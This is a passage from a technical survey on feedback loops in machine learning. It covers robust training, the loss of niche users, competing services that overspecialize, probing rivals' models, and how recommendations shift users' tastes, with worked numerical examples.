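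*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) reports that robust training often performed poorly on larger data sets. The tasks were predicting whether defendants would reoffend (COMPAS), recognising blond hair in photographs (CelebA) and detecting toxic comments (CivilComments). Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy for the worst-served group, in per cent.

| Data set | Average-loss training | Robust training | Robust training that discards outliers |
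|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 67.9 / 67.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 82.2 / 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 65.6 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

On CelebA, robust training raised accuracy for the worst group by 14 points but lowered average accuracy by 11. On COMPAS, it made both worse. Accuracy also swung widely during training, so the result depended heavily on when training stopped.

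Zhai and colleagues traced much of the trouble with robust training to outliers, such as examples with wrong labels. Outliers have high losses, and robust training puts most weight on high-loss examples. When they removed the 1,000 worst-fitting of 5,049 COMPAS examples, robust training became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels brought the problem back. Their own method, shown in the last column of the table, discards the small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each training step and applies robust training to the rest.

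Discarding high-loss examples can harm the people robust training is meant to help, because a very small group of poorly served users can look just like noise. On CelebA, the method worked best when it discarded 0.5% of examples, and the smallest group made up only about 0.8%.

The accuracies in the table also depend on group labels, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the best model from each training run. They found no satisfactory way to choose without labels. An operator who trains without labels may still need a small labelled sample to decide which model to deploy.

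Better algorithms are unlikely to eliminate the problem. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that no learner can guarantee a small disparity between groups without further assumptions about the data. This holds even when a perfect model exists, because random sampling alone can leave some group badly served.

### The share at which niche users start to leave

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, new users arrive at a fixed rate however good the service is. *Stay or Stray* instead models how the quality of recommendations changes how often people visit. Its users belong to a popular or a niche class, and the recommender guesses each visitor's class from numerical features. A correct guess slightly raises that class's visit rate, and a wrong guess lowers it.

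The operator updates the model after every visit, while visit rates change slowly because people tolerate some bad recommendations. The analysis therefore treats the model as always fully fitted to the current visitors and tracks only the two classes' visit rates. A class's rate rises whenever the model is right for more than half of that class. The fitted model is always right for more than half of at least one class, so the system can't lose both.

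The main result is a threshold for the popular class's share of the population, above which niche users visit less and less. Rearranged, it implies that niche visits keep rising as long as

popular visits × overlap < niche visits

Overlap measures how closely the average popular user resembles the average niche user in the features, relative to how distinctive the niche users' own features are. If both classes visit equally often, the threshold is 1 / (1 + overlap), which is 80% for an overlap of 0.25 and 50% for an overlap of 1. When the overlap exceeds 1, the system can lose niche users even if they are the majority. In one simulation, niche users left even though the two classes were the same size.

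The threshold also moves, because popular users visit more often as the service improves for them. In another simulation, each class made up half the population and started with a visit rate of 50%, so each accounted for 25 visits per 100 time steps. The overlap was about 0.88, and 25 × 0.88 = 22 is less than 25, so both rates rose, but the popular rate rose faster. When the popular rate reached 60%, the niche rate was still below 51%, and 30 × 0.88 = 26 exceeded the 25 niche visits. The threshold had dropped from 53% to 49%, below the popular class's 50% share of the population. Niche visits then fell towards zero, although their initial rise would have given an operator no reason to worry.

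The service keeps both classes, whatever their shares, if the overlap stays negative, meaning that the average features of the two classes point in opposite directions. If the overlap is positive, the service can keep both only if the popular share lies within a certain range, because too small a share would drive away the popular users instead. More varied features within a class and a stronger regularization penalty both lower the threshold. A stronger penalty helps retraining settle when feedback is strong, but it can also make it easier to lose a group.

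### The test on a music service

*Stay or Stray* analysed about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. It counted users as niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with less popular items, and as departed after 30 days without an interaction. Niche-heavy users left at a higher rate. Users who left had also tended to click on items lower in the list of recommendations, which suggests that the service had ranked the items they wanted too low.

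For the second part of the test, a simulation, the researchers computed numerical features for each user from the logs, divided the users into two classes and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class. The fitted values met the condition for losing niche users, and the simulated system did lose them over 100,000 steps.

This test shows that the model predicts the loss of niche users for the class sizes and features of at least one real service. It is weaker evidence that the proposed mechanism caused the observed departures, because the simulated users left according to the model's own rule. The simulated losses were also more extreme than those in the logs, where many niche-heavy users stayed and some popular-heavy ones left. A stricter test would be to predict from early logs which users leave later, or to improve recommendations for a random sample of niche users and see whether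 more of them stay.

The proposed remedy is to balance accuracy between the classes, and *Stay or Stray* reports that this reduced the bias towards popular users in experiments. Under the paper's assumptions, some linear model always predicts correctly for more than half of each class, whatever the class sizes. This suggests that the service loses niche users because training minimizes the average error, and that a different training objective could keep them.

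### Learning newcomers' tastes before they leave

All these remedies need data on the people at risk, and newcomers have provided hardly any. A recommender learns their tastes by exploring, which means recommending items they may not like. A bad recommendation can drive them away before the system has learned anything useful.

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this problem. Dissatisfied users may leave for good, and the system starts with no information about a user's type or what each type likes. With two types of user, simple learning methods fail, but the paper gives an algorithm whose total shortfall from the best possible policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, the shortfall per user is about a tenth as large.

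*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a service that knows what each type of user likes but not which type a visitor is. The session ends as soon as the visitor dislikes an item. In the paper's example, the two types are equally common, and the table gives the chance that each type likes an item from each category.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
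|---|---|---|
| Category X | 95% | 10% |
| Category Y | 79% | 81% |

The greedy policy always recommends the category with the best immediate chance of a like. That category is Y, at 80% on average, and recommending it yields an average of 4.01 likes per session. The optimal policy always recommends X and yields an average of 9.55. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that in most such problems the optimal policy stops exploring after finitely many recommendations and then stays with one category.

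The optimal policy has a higher average but serves type 2 visitors poorly. Under it, type 1 visitors give 19 likes on average, while type 2 visitors give only 0.11 because nine in ten type 2 visitors leave after the first item. Under the greedy policy, type 2 visitors give 4.26 likes on average. An exploration policy that maximizes average engagement can therefore drive away a whole group, just as training to minimize average loss can. If the service knew each visitor's type from the start, for instance by asking about their tastes, it could show each type its preferred category. Sessions would then average 11.6 likes, and neither group would be worse off than under the greedy policy.

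*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) proposes a method for showing existing users items they haven't seen before while limiting the loss in recommendation value. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that further novelty can stop benefiting users well before the usual performance measures drop sharply. An operator who keeps adding novelty until average accuracy falls may therefore have gone too far for some users.

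### Warning signs

Several signs can show that a service is losing a group of users before the whole group has left. To see them, the operator needs to group its users, and it can do this by behaviour if it has no demographic data. A music service could group newcomers by the share of less popular songs they play, or by the size of its prediction error for them in their first month.

| Sign | What speaks for it | How it can mislead |
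|---|---|---|
| Retention falls steeply as prediction error rises | The slope helps decide whether an equal split is stable in the model of Hashimoto and colleagues | Users with high errors may leave for other reasons |
| A group's share of current users is well below its share of newcomers | In the music example, group B has 30% of users after ten months but half of the newcomers | A bad reputation may also keep newcomers away, which hides the gap |
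| Users often choose items far down the list | Users who later left did this in the logs of *Stay or Stray* | Some people simply like to browse |
| Error falls for current users but rises on a fixed sample of past newcomers | The two risks in the music example move apart in this way | Tastes change, so an old sample becomes outdated |

The first two signs are the most useful early on, because they can appear while the group is still large enough to provide training data. Departures also distort A/B tests, because the two versions soon have different kinds of users.

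### Choosing a remedy

If the operator can tell the groups apart, the best remedy is usually to serve each group separately. In the music example, a setting of 0 for group A and 1 for group B would reduce everyone's risk to zero. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends this idea to data without group labels by inferring the groups and fitting a classifier to each. It proves that the gap between this result and what true labels would allow depends on how much the inferred groups differ from the real ones. A separate model also needs enough data from its group, which is a reason to act before many of the group's users leave.

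When one model has to serve everyone, the operator can rebalance the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) studied a version that takes little computation because it refits only the final layer of a neural network on held-out data. Accuracy for the worst group depended strongly on how much better balanced the held-out data was than the original training data. An operator who can collect more data must also decide from whom, and *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) derives the best way to divide a limited sample between groups. Robust training is still an option when labels are missing, if the data is fairly clean. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using it to ensure fairness in lending, criminal justice or admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

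A fairness rule may not keep people from leaving if it equalizes something other than what makes them leave. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, simulated several rules in a model where people leave because of errors. Using the same cutoff for both groups, equalizing their approval rates and equalizing their false-positive rates all led to one group dominating the population, in some cases the group with fewer arrivals. Equalizing the groups' average loss kept their sizes in proportion to their arrivals. Lending would need a different rule if people leave because of rejections instead of errors. The operator has to find out why people leave before deciding what to equalize, and should check that the chosen rule doesn't achieve equality just by serving the larger group worse.

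Keeping niche listeners also requires musicians who make niche music. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models a platform where creators leave if few people see their work and viewers leave if the content is poor. Always recommending what viewers like best now can concentrate attention on a few kinds of creator and drive away the rest. In one simulation, this policy eventually served viewers worse than random recommendations did. The paper's alternative is to estimate how many viewers and creators of each kind would remain in the long run, then choose the recommendations that would serve that future population best. This outperformed both other policies in several simulations, including some based on data from a video app. A simpler measure is to guarantee each kind of creator some exposure, which makes viewers somewhat less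 satisfied now but keeps niche content available.

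## Judging accuracy when users can choose a competitor

In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, a listener who leaves a music service is gone. When several services compete, that listener can join another, which then learns from the listener's data. Dean and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) proved that the average loss people experience never rises as users switch and services retrain. Narang and colleagues proved that the gap between observed-user risk and full-population risk can be arbitrarily large. The two results are compatible because Dean and colleagues count only the loss people experience at the services they use.

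### How users and services adjust to each other

Dean and colleagues divide the population into groups of fixed size. Each group splits its members, or their time, among the services, which do not know which group a user belongs to. A group can also be a kind of task, so one person may use one chatbot for homework questions and another for creative writing.

Users drift towards the services that are more accurate for them. In one version of the model, the fraction of a group at each service changes in proportion to

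old fraction × e^(−speed × risk)

where risk is the group's average loss at that service. Each service meanwhile retrains on its current users, either completely or by a small step. The theory needs only two properties. Switching must never raise a group's average loss under the current models, and retraining must never raise a service's average loss on its current users. Nobody has to plan ahead.

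Total risk is the average loss over the whole population when everyone uses the service they have chosen. To calculate it, multiply three numbers for every pair of a group and a service, and add up the results:

group's share of the population × fraction of the group at the service × group's risk there

The proof that total risk never rises has two parts, one for switching and one for retraining. While users switch, the models stay fixed and no group's loss rises. Total risk is the average of the groups' losses, weighted by group size, so it cannot rise either. While services retrain, users stay where they are and no service's observed-user risk rises. Total risk is also the average of these risks, weighted by each service's number of users, so it cannot rise in this step.

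Mathematicians call a quantity that can only fall in this way a potential function. If users and services also keep making improvements as long as any are available, the market can settle stably only at a local minimum of total risk, where no small change would reduce that risk.

### An example with two stable outcomes

Suppose again that each music service has a single setting for how much unfamiliar music it plays, and that a listener's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their ideal. Cautious listeners (40% of the population) have an ideal of 0, moderate listeners (40%) have an ideal of 1, and adventurous listeners (20%) have an ideal of 3.

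A single service that serves everyone chooses the average ideal, 1, so total risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2.

Now suppose two services, A with a setting of 0.9 and B with a setting of 1.3, compete for listeners who switch at once to the closer one. Cautious and moderate listeners choose A, and adventurous listeners choose B, for a total risk of 0.91. After retraining, A moves to 0.5 and B to 3, which lowers total risk to 0.2, and nobody wants to switch again. But the guarantee applies only to total risk, and the loss for moderate listeners rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

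If A starts at 0.7 and B at 1.1, moderate listeners are closer to B. Retraining then moves A to 0, the ideal of the cautious listeners, and B to (0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.6 = 1.67. Total risk settles at 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 1.78 = 0.533, more than two and a half times the risk the market could have reached from a slightly different start. This outcome is also stable, because moderate listeners are 0.67 from B and 1 from A.

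If the adventurous listeners' ideal moves from 3 towards 4, the total risk of the poor outcome rises towards 1.2, while that of the good outcome stays at 0.2. Beyond 4, the moderate listeners would switch to A and the market would leave the poor outcome. With a smaller adventurous group that is further from the others, the ratio of the poor outcome's total risk to the good outcome's can be arbitrarily large. Dean and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although the settings printed in their example do not minimize the services' losses.

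### Why each group ends up with one service

The moderate listeners might seem able to split between A and B. If a quarter of them use A with all the cautious listeners, and the rest use B with all the adventurous ones, retraining puts A at 0.2 and B at 1.8. Both settings are 0.8 from the moderate ideal, so no one has a reason to switch, and total risk is 0.56.

This balance is unstable. If the share of moderate listeners at A rises from 25% to 30%, retraining moves A to 0.23, closer to their ideal, and B to 1.83, further from it. More of them then switch to A, and retraining moves A closer still, until all of them use A and total risk is 0.2. A small change in the other direction leads them all to switch to B, and total risk is then 0.533.

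Dean and colleagues prove that the same happens in general. For any fixed pair of models, total risk changes along a straight line as listeners move from one service to the other. If the services always retrain fully, the total risk at each division of listeners is the lowest value on any of these lines. These lowest values form a curve that bends downwards at both ends, as 0.533, 0.56 and 0.2 do here, so its low points are at the ends, where the whole group uses one service.

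The exception is a group for which several services are already as good as possible. Its members can stay divided, because moving them does not change any model in a way that matters to them. An arbitrarily small change in the groups' losses can eliminate this exception. The theorem also requires that users eventually leave every inferior service. If a group always spends 20% of its time at one service out of habit, total risk still never rises, but the group can stay divided.

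The process closely resembles k-means clustering, a standard method that assigns each data point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. In the market, the points are groups of users and the centres are services. Groups are reassigned when they switch services, and services move when they retrain. When loss depends only on distance, the clusters in a stable outcome don't overlap, as in k-means, so one service cannot keep both the cautious and the adventurous listeners while another keeps the moderate ones.

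The result of k-means also depends on where the centres start, and finding the best clustering is computationally hard in general, even for two clusters. A market of short-sighted users and services is therefore not guaranteed to reach the best outcome. An operator that runs several models for different audiences can choose where they start. *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users* (Bose and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for choosing these starting points that keeps total loss within a factor of the lowest possible, and this factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Competitors would have to coordinate to use the method, which is unlikely.

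### Whether more services help

Dean and colleagues also studied what happens when a service splits into two identical copies that share its users equally. Unless the original already served each of its groups as well as possible, this arrangement is unstable, and a small disturbance leads to a lower total risk. In a simulation with 50 groups, they began with two services and repeatedly split a randomly chosen service. Total risk fell, but some groups ended up worse off. Likewise, the moderate listeners in the example have no loss with one service but a loss of 0.25 or 0.44 with two.

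The theory assumes that a service can measure its users' average loss exactly, however few users it has. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the forerunner of this line of work, simulated services with limited data. Users arrived one at a time and tended to choose a service that predicted their case correctly, and only that service received their data. When users chose at random, all services stayed close to average. When users nearly always chose a service that predicted correctly, four neural networks trained to recognise five hand postures each became good at one or two postures and poor at the others.

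Better-informed users got better predictions, but the services became less accurate on the full population. For linear regression with perfectly informed users, Ginart and colleagues proved that the average full-population risk of k competing services can be at least 2k / (k + 1) times that of a single service. This factor is 1.33 for two services and approaches 2 as the number of services grows.

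More competitors also meant less data for each. In several experiments, the accuracy users experienced rose and then fell as the number of services grew. With one simple method on the posture data, accuracy was highest with 16 services. Platforms' strategic choices can also limit the benefits of competition. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), platforms choose their models to win market share, and adding platforms or models does not always make users better off or the market more diverse.

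### What observed-user risk leaves out

The operators of A and B see only their own users' losses. The table also shows the loss each service would cause if the whole population used it.

| Market | Service's setting | Share of listeners | Observed-user risk | Full-population risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 1 | 100% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Good outcome, A | 0.5 | 80% | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| Good outcome, B | 3 | 20% | 0 | 5.2 |
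| Poor outcome, A | 0 | 40% | 0 | 2.2 |
| Poor outcome, B | 1.67 | 60% | 0.89 | 1.64 |

Every competing service has a lower observed-user risk and a higher full-population risk than the single service. The outcome that is best for listeners includes the service with the highest full-population risk, 5.2. Neither operator can calculate total risk alone, because it also depends on the other operator's losses.

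Narang and colleagues show how extreme this difference can become. In their model, each user goes to a fixed favourite service with some probability, and otherwise to the most accurate one. They call a service overspecialized when it fits its own users closely but serves the rest of the population badly. Such a service does not attract people outside its base, so it collects no data about them.

The theorem covers markets in which t is at least one half. For any low level of risk and any high one, there is a market where some single model has a full-population risk below the low level, but one of the services ends up above the high level. In the music version of this construction, niche listeners are 1% of the population, have an ideal setting of 10 and prefer service N. Mainstream listeners are the other 99%, have an ideal setting of 0 and prefer service M. The best single setting is 0.1,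 which has a full-population risk of 0.99. The market instead settles with N at 10 and M at 0. N then has no loss on its own users but a full-population risk of 99.

To see why the market must settle there, consider the listeners who choose on accuracy. Within each group they all make the same choice. If they all chose N, only loyal mainstream listeners would remain at M, so M would move to 0 and mainstream listeners who care about accuracy would prefer it. For the same reason they cannot all choose M. Nor can the accuracy-seekers of each group settle at the other group's favourite. With t above one half, N would still have most of the niche listeners and a minority of the mainstream ones, so its setting would be higher than M's and the accuracy-seekers would switch back. The only possibility left is that everyone uses their favourite. (At exactly one half, N and M would be identical after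 such a swap, so the proof strictly needs a t above one half.)

When t is below one half, the swapped arrangement can also persist, and the starting models influence where the market settles. The theorem does not cover this case, but simulations with t = 0.3 produced large gaps. In one simulation, five services used census records to predict whether people had a job. The worst service was right for about 47% of the population, compared with 79% for a model trained on everyone's data.

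In this construction, a service's risk can be "arbitrarily bad" only because its group can be arbitrarily small. N's full-population risk is 100 times that of the best single model because its group is a hundredth of the population. With two equal groups, it would be only twice as high. The theorem is therefore most worrying for small services, and it proves that such markets exist but doesn't show that they are typical.

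It is also consistent with the falling total risk. In the market with N and M, every listener uses a service that suits them perfectly, so total risk is zero. The risk of 99 at N comes almost entirely from the loss of people who do not use N. Narang and colleagues themselves use the summed loss on observed users as a potential function in their proof that the services' models converge. They build on a method from Su and Dean's *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (2024), in which the chosen service adjusts its model slightly after each user.

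Those people matter if N wants to grow, or if M closes. In the good outcome of the earlier example, if A closed, everyone would be left with B's setting of 3. The average loss would then be 5.2, more than four times the loss under a single service trained on everyone. B could recover by retraining on its new users, but only if they stayed long enough to provide data.

Real markets are often divided in this way. Dean and colleagues point out that most people who stream music use Tencent in China, Spotify in Mexico and Anghami in the Middle East and North Africa. Retraining can reinforce this division, though they do not claim it is the main cause. For example, if many Western listeners put Arabic and Indian music in the same playlists, Spotify may learn to associate the two. Listeners from those cultures may find the recommendations poor or even offensive and go elsewhere, so Spotify never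 gets the data that would correct the mistake.

### Learning from rivals' predictions

A service that never sees some users can still find out what its rivals predict for them. For example, a streaming company could open an account with a competitor and record its recommendations. Narang and colleagues call this probing and turn it into an algorithm.

The service first samples people or cases from the whole population. It needs their features, such as age or the text of a question, but not the true outcomes. It gets a prediction for each case from one or more rivals and stores the median prediction in place of the true outcome. It then trains as usual on the users who choose it, and in every round it also takes a training step on a random stored case. A weight p sets how much the stored cases count, and a small penalty keeps the model's parameters from growing too large.

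With enough queries and a suitable penalty, the algorithm comes with a guarantee for squared error. With high probability, it settles at a model for which

full-population risk ≤ (6 + 2/p) × best risk + 6 × label error

Best risk is the full-population risk of the best single model, and label error is the average squared difference between the stored answers and the true outcomes. The bound is loose, allowing more than six times the best risk even with perfect labels, but ordinary training has no such bound. A small p raises the bound because the service then learns mostly from its own users.

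The guarantee is useful only if the stored answers are good. Narang and colleagues describe four conditions under which the answers are good. The service's rivals have to be better for this to hold when the service knows less about the market.

| Condition | What the service must know | What must be true of its rivals | Whom it asks | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good majority | Nothing | More than half of all services are close to the best single model | Everyone | About twice the best risk, plus a term for the distance from the best model |
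| Market leader | Which service leads | The leader has a low full-population risk | The leader | At most the leader's risk |
| Partial knowledge | A group of mostly good rivals | More than half of that group are close to the best single model | That group | As for a good majority |
| Known preferences | Each person's favourite service | Each service fits the people who prefer it | The person's favourite | At most the best risk |

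The last condition works even if every rival is overspecialized. Each service predicts well for the people who prefer it, so the combined answers of several specialists can be at least as accurate as those of the best single model.

In the main experiments, users had t = 0.7 and the probing service knew their preferences. On census records of 38,221 people in Alabama, probing raised the service's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to 78%, one point below that of a model trained on everyone's data. Few queries were needed in a separate test, where accuracy was about 68% with 5 queries, 78% with 50 and 79% with 100. The proof requires far more, a number that grows with the fourth power of 1 / best risk. On film ratings from the MovieLens data set, probing reduced the service's squared error from about 6.2 to 3.5, compared with about 2.95 for a model trained on all the data.

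Probing also worked under other conditions. A service that learned only from a market leader improved from 55% to 75% on the census task, and one that used the median of all services improved from 52% to 77%. Sending some queries to the wrong rival did little harm. When two services probed at the same time, both came within about one percentage point of the model trained on everyone's data.

These experiments used real records, but the markets were artificial. For the census and film data, the researchers sorted people into clusters by their features and gave each cluster a favourite service. This made preferences easy to infer from features, which may not be the case where people choose by habit or price. Almost all the models were linear, although a small neural network showed the same pattern on the census data. The service queried its rivals only once, at the start, so in practice its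 stored answers would become outdated as tastes and rivals changed. Narang and colleagues warn that continuous querying could make the market unstable, because the services would be learning from each other's changing models.

A more basic problem is that probing can harm the people who already use the service. Suppose N queries M with a weight of p = 1. M's answer is always 0, and N's own users are only 1% of the population, so N's setting falls from 10 to 0.1 / 1.01 = 0.099. N's full-population risk drops from 99 to 0.99, almost the lowest possible, but its own users' loss rises from 0 to 98, and they stay only because M is slightly worse for them.

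This happens because no single setting suits both groups. In the census experiments, one model could serve the whole population fairly well, so there was more to gain. An operator can check for this problem by raising p in small steps and watching the loss of its current users. If that loss rises sharply, the service needs a separate model for newcomers.

Contracts may rule out probing a competitor's model. Developers often train language models on another model's outputs, as they did with Alpaca and Vicuna, which both learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. The market leader is often the most useful rival to query, and it also has the most reason to forbid such use.

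A service can avoid this obstacle by collecting true outcomes from a random sample of the population, for instance by paying non-users to rate recommendations. In Ginart and colleagues' theory, the harm from specialization shrinks as the initial random sample grows, though more slowly for linear regression than for methods that compare each case with similar past ones. The operator can also use such a sample to measure risk across the full population directly, which it cannot do with rivals' predictions.

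Competitors can also agree to share data. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) models firms that always predict better when they share data but may lose market share if their rivals improve more. In its experiments, sharing was especially profitable when the task was hard or the firms' data sets were already similar. Overspecialized services have very different data, so they may profit less from sharing even though they need it most.

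### When specialization is desirable

Specialization benefits users when their needs differ, they can tell which service suits them, and they can easily switch to it. Chatbots seem to come close to meeting these conditions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat services, found that more than four in five respondents used at least two of them and more than half used three or more. Claude, for example, scored highest for technical tasks and had many software developers among its users. If people can switch services for a different task, a service that is weak at some tasks does them little harm. The respondents were active users, so the survey may underrepresent people who rely on one chatbot out of habit.

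Observed-user risk may then be enough for an operator with no plans to expand, as long as it also tracks how many users leave. An operator that wants to attract new groups should test its model on them before advertising to them.

Specialization can separate users by race. Dean and colleagues ran their model on California commuting data, with three services and six racial groups that each began almost evenly divided among the services. Each group ended up with a single service, although no service was designed to separate them. The predictions were more accurate overall, but this result would be unacceptable where each service should have a representative mix of users.

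Some users also have no choice of service, such as when a school or employer picks one system for everyone. A model trained on data from a different population can fit these users poorly even if it scores well on its current users. The buyer should test it on a random sample of the people who will have to use it.

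## Allowing for tastes that recommendations change

In the models of departure and competition, each listener has a fixed ideal and only decides where to listen. But someone who stays with one music service for years may come to want different music because of what the service has played.

A change in taste caused by recommendations lasts longer than the effect of placement. Listeners who play a song only because it is at the top of the screen stop when the service moves it down, but those who have come to like it look for it and for similar songs even after the service stops recommending it. The data then depends on past recommendations as well as on the current model.

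### How taste follows recommendations

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person's taste and each item as arrows of length 1 (unit vectors), whose directions stand for features such as genre. The person's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The service observes this affinity through ratings or listening time.

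Each recommendation changes the person's taste:

new taste = old taste + step × affinity × item, rescaled to length 1

A positive affinity turns the taste towards the item, and a negative affinity turns it away. Researchers who study opinions call this biased assimilation.

Suppose a listener's taste is at 60 degrees to a song and the step is 0.5. The affinity is 0.5, so the first play adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the song's arrow to the taste. The angle shrinks to 49 degrees and the affinity rises to 0.65. Each play divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + step, which is 1.5 here.

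| Plays so far | Angle to the song | Affinity for the song | Affinity for music that matched the original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 49° | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 38° | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Very many | 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the service had predicted an affinity of 0.89 from the start, its error would have fallen from 0.39 to zero after three plays. The prediction became accurate because the listener's taste had changed, so rising accuracy does not prove that the service is serving the listener better. Music that matched the original taste would have had an affinity of 1 from the first play.

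People may become harder to influence over time, but their tastes can still change. If the step shrinks from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, nine plays still reduce the angle from 60 degrees to about 10.

### How little a system needs to know

Dean and Morgenstern measure a recommender's regret by adding up how far the affinity for each recommendation falls short of 1. They prove that if a service keeps recommending one item that the person likes at least slightly at the start, the regret never exceeds a fixed limit.

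In the example, the regret over the listener's whole life is about 1.26. For a song that starts only 10 degrees from the listener's taste, it is about 0.03. The second song is a far better match, but after 1,000 plays the average affinity is above 0.998 for both. Long-run ratings are therefore nearly the same for a service with accurate estimates of its listeners' tastes and one that can only identify songs they don't dislike.

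Dean and Morgenstern's procedure lets a service learn this much while its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. The procedure needs two items that point in sufficiently different directions, one that the person likes and one that they dislike. The service picks one of the two at random, recommends it repeatedly, and adds up the noisy ratings. If the total is negative, it switches permanently to the other item.

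If the service recommends to each person the item they like best, each person's taste ends up at the catalogue item nearest to it. With fewer items than people, tastes become less varied, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. If everyone receives the same item, the same model produces polarization, in which people who liked the item at first move towards it and the rest move to the opposite extreme.

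### Keeping tastes where they were

Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose aiming instead to keep each person's taste close to where it started. Always recommending the closest item does not achieve this. If that item is 30 degrees away, the taste gradually moves all the way to it.

A random mixture of items can do better. Suppose the catalogue has two songs, one 30 degrees to each side of the listener's taste, and the service plays each half the time. On average, their sideways pulls on that taste cancel, so it stays between them.

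To find the right mixture in general, the operator multiplies each item's arrow by its transpose and averages the resulting matrices, weighted by how often the service recommends each item. If people's steps shrink over time, taste converges with high probability to the direction that this average matrix stretches most, its dominant eigenvector. The operator therefore needs recommendation frequencies that make the original taste this eigenvector. Standard convex optimization can find them if they exist.

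Recommendations can't keep a listener's tastes stable if the available items are too far from those tastes. If two songs lie 50 degrees from a listener's tastes, one on either side, a slight lean towards one song raises the listener's affinity for it and lowers their affinity for the other. The lean grows until the listener likes one song and dislikes the other. The limit in this symmetric example is 45 degrees. People with niche tastes are probably the hardest to protect, because the catalogue holds few items close to their tastes.

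Keeping tastes stationary also lowers ratings. In the 30-degree example, the listener's affinity for both songs stays at about 0.87, whereas playing one song repeatedly would raise the listener's affinity for it to 1. In a long A/B test that compared ratings, the policy that changes people's tastes would score higher.

The service must also know the original taste, but each recommendation it makes to learn that taste also changes it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that noise-free reactions are enough to distinguish the original taste from nearby alternatives if the recommended items cover all the features. They leave open whether noisy reactions are enough.

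### Whether tastes settle

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, taste stops changing once it matches a repeated item. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a study by researchers at Harvard and Facebook, describe a system that has no stable point unless someone intervenes. The system gives each item a score, s, converts it into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, and recommends high-scoring items more often. Users react more strongly than the system predicts:

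actual chance − predicted chance = sensitivity × room × 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Room is the distance from the predicted chance to 100% for a positive score, or to zero for a negative one. With a sensitivity of 0.5, an item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted chance of 62% but an actual chance of 79%. For a score of −0.5, the predicted chance is 38% and the actual chance is 21%. The system then raises the first score and lowers the second, and users' reactions become more extreme again.

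The only fixed point is complete indifference to everything, and Kalimeris and colleagues prove that any departure from it grows. Near indifference, their formula implies a feedback strength of 1 + 4.66 × sensitivity, which is 3.3 in this example and above 1 for every user with any sensitivity. The instability follows from the assumption that people always react more strongly than predicted.

The lack of a stable point may matter less in practice than it seems, because under the same formula the drift becomes tiny once a preference is strong. At a score of 3, the predicted chance is 95% and the actual chance is only 0.002 percentage points higher. In theory, tastes keep becoming more extreme, but so slowly that they almost stop changing. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how fast the process is.

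Their simulations also showed that when a user was interested in objectionable content, the system recommended it more and more, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that resembled the objectionable ones led to them, so removing most of the objectionable items did not stop the increase. Updating the user's profile more slowly did reduce it.

How strongly a system favours its best guess can also decide where tastes end up. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a recommender that assumes fixed tastes while its recommendations pull those tastes towards them. For two opposite items, at +1 and −1, their equations imply that taste can settle only where

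taste = tanh(a × taste)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and a measures how strongly the system favours the item it thinks the user prefers. If a is at most 1, the user ends up neutral and sees both items equally often. If a is 1.5, the user's taste moves to about +0.86 or −0.86, and one item gets 93% of the recommendations. The system's estimate of the user's taste becomes correct in both cases, so you can't tell from its accuracy whether it has polarized the user.

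These models leave out forces that work in the opposite direction. Suppose recommendations move a listener's taste a fifth of the remaining distance towards a song each month, while old habits and friends draw it back by a tenth of its distance from the original taste. The taste settles two thirds of the way to the song, where the two effects balance, and returns to the original if the service stops playing the song. Boredom makes the feedback negative, because a high predicted liking leads to more plays, which reduce the actual liking. Retraining may then overshoot, but it does not push the taste steadily to an extreme.

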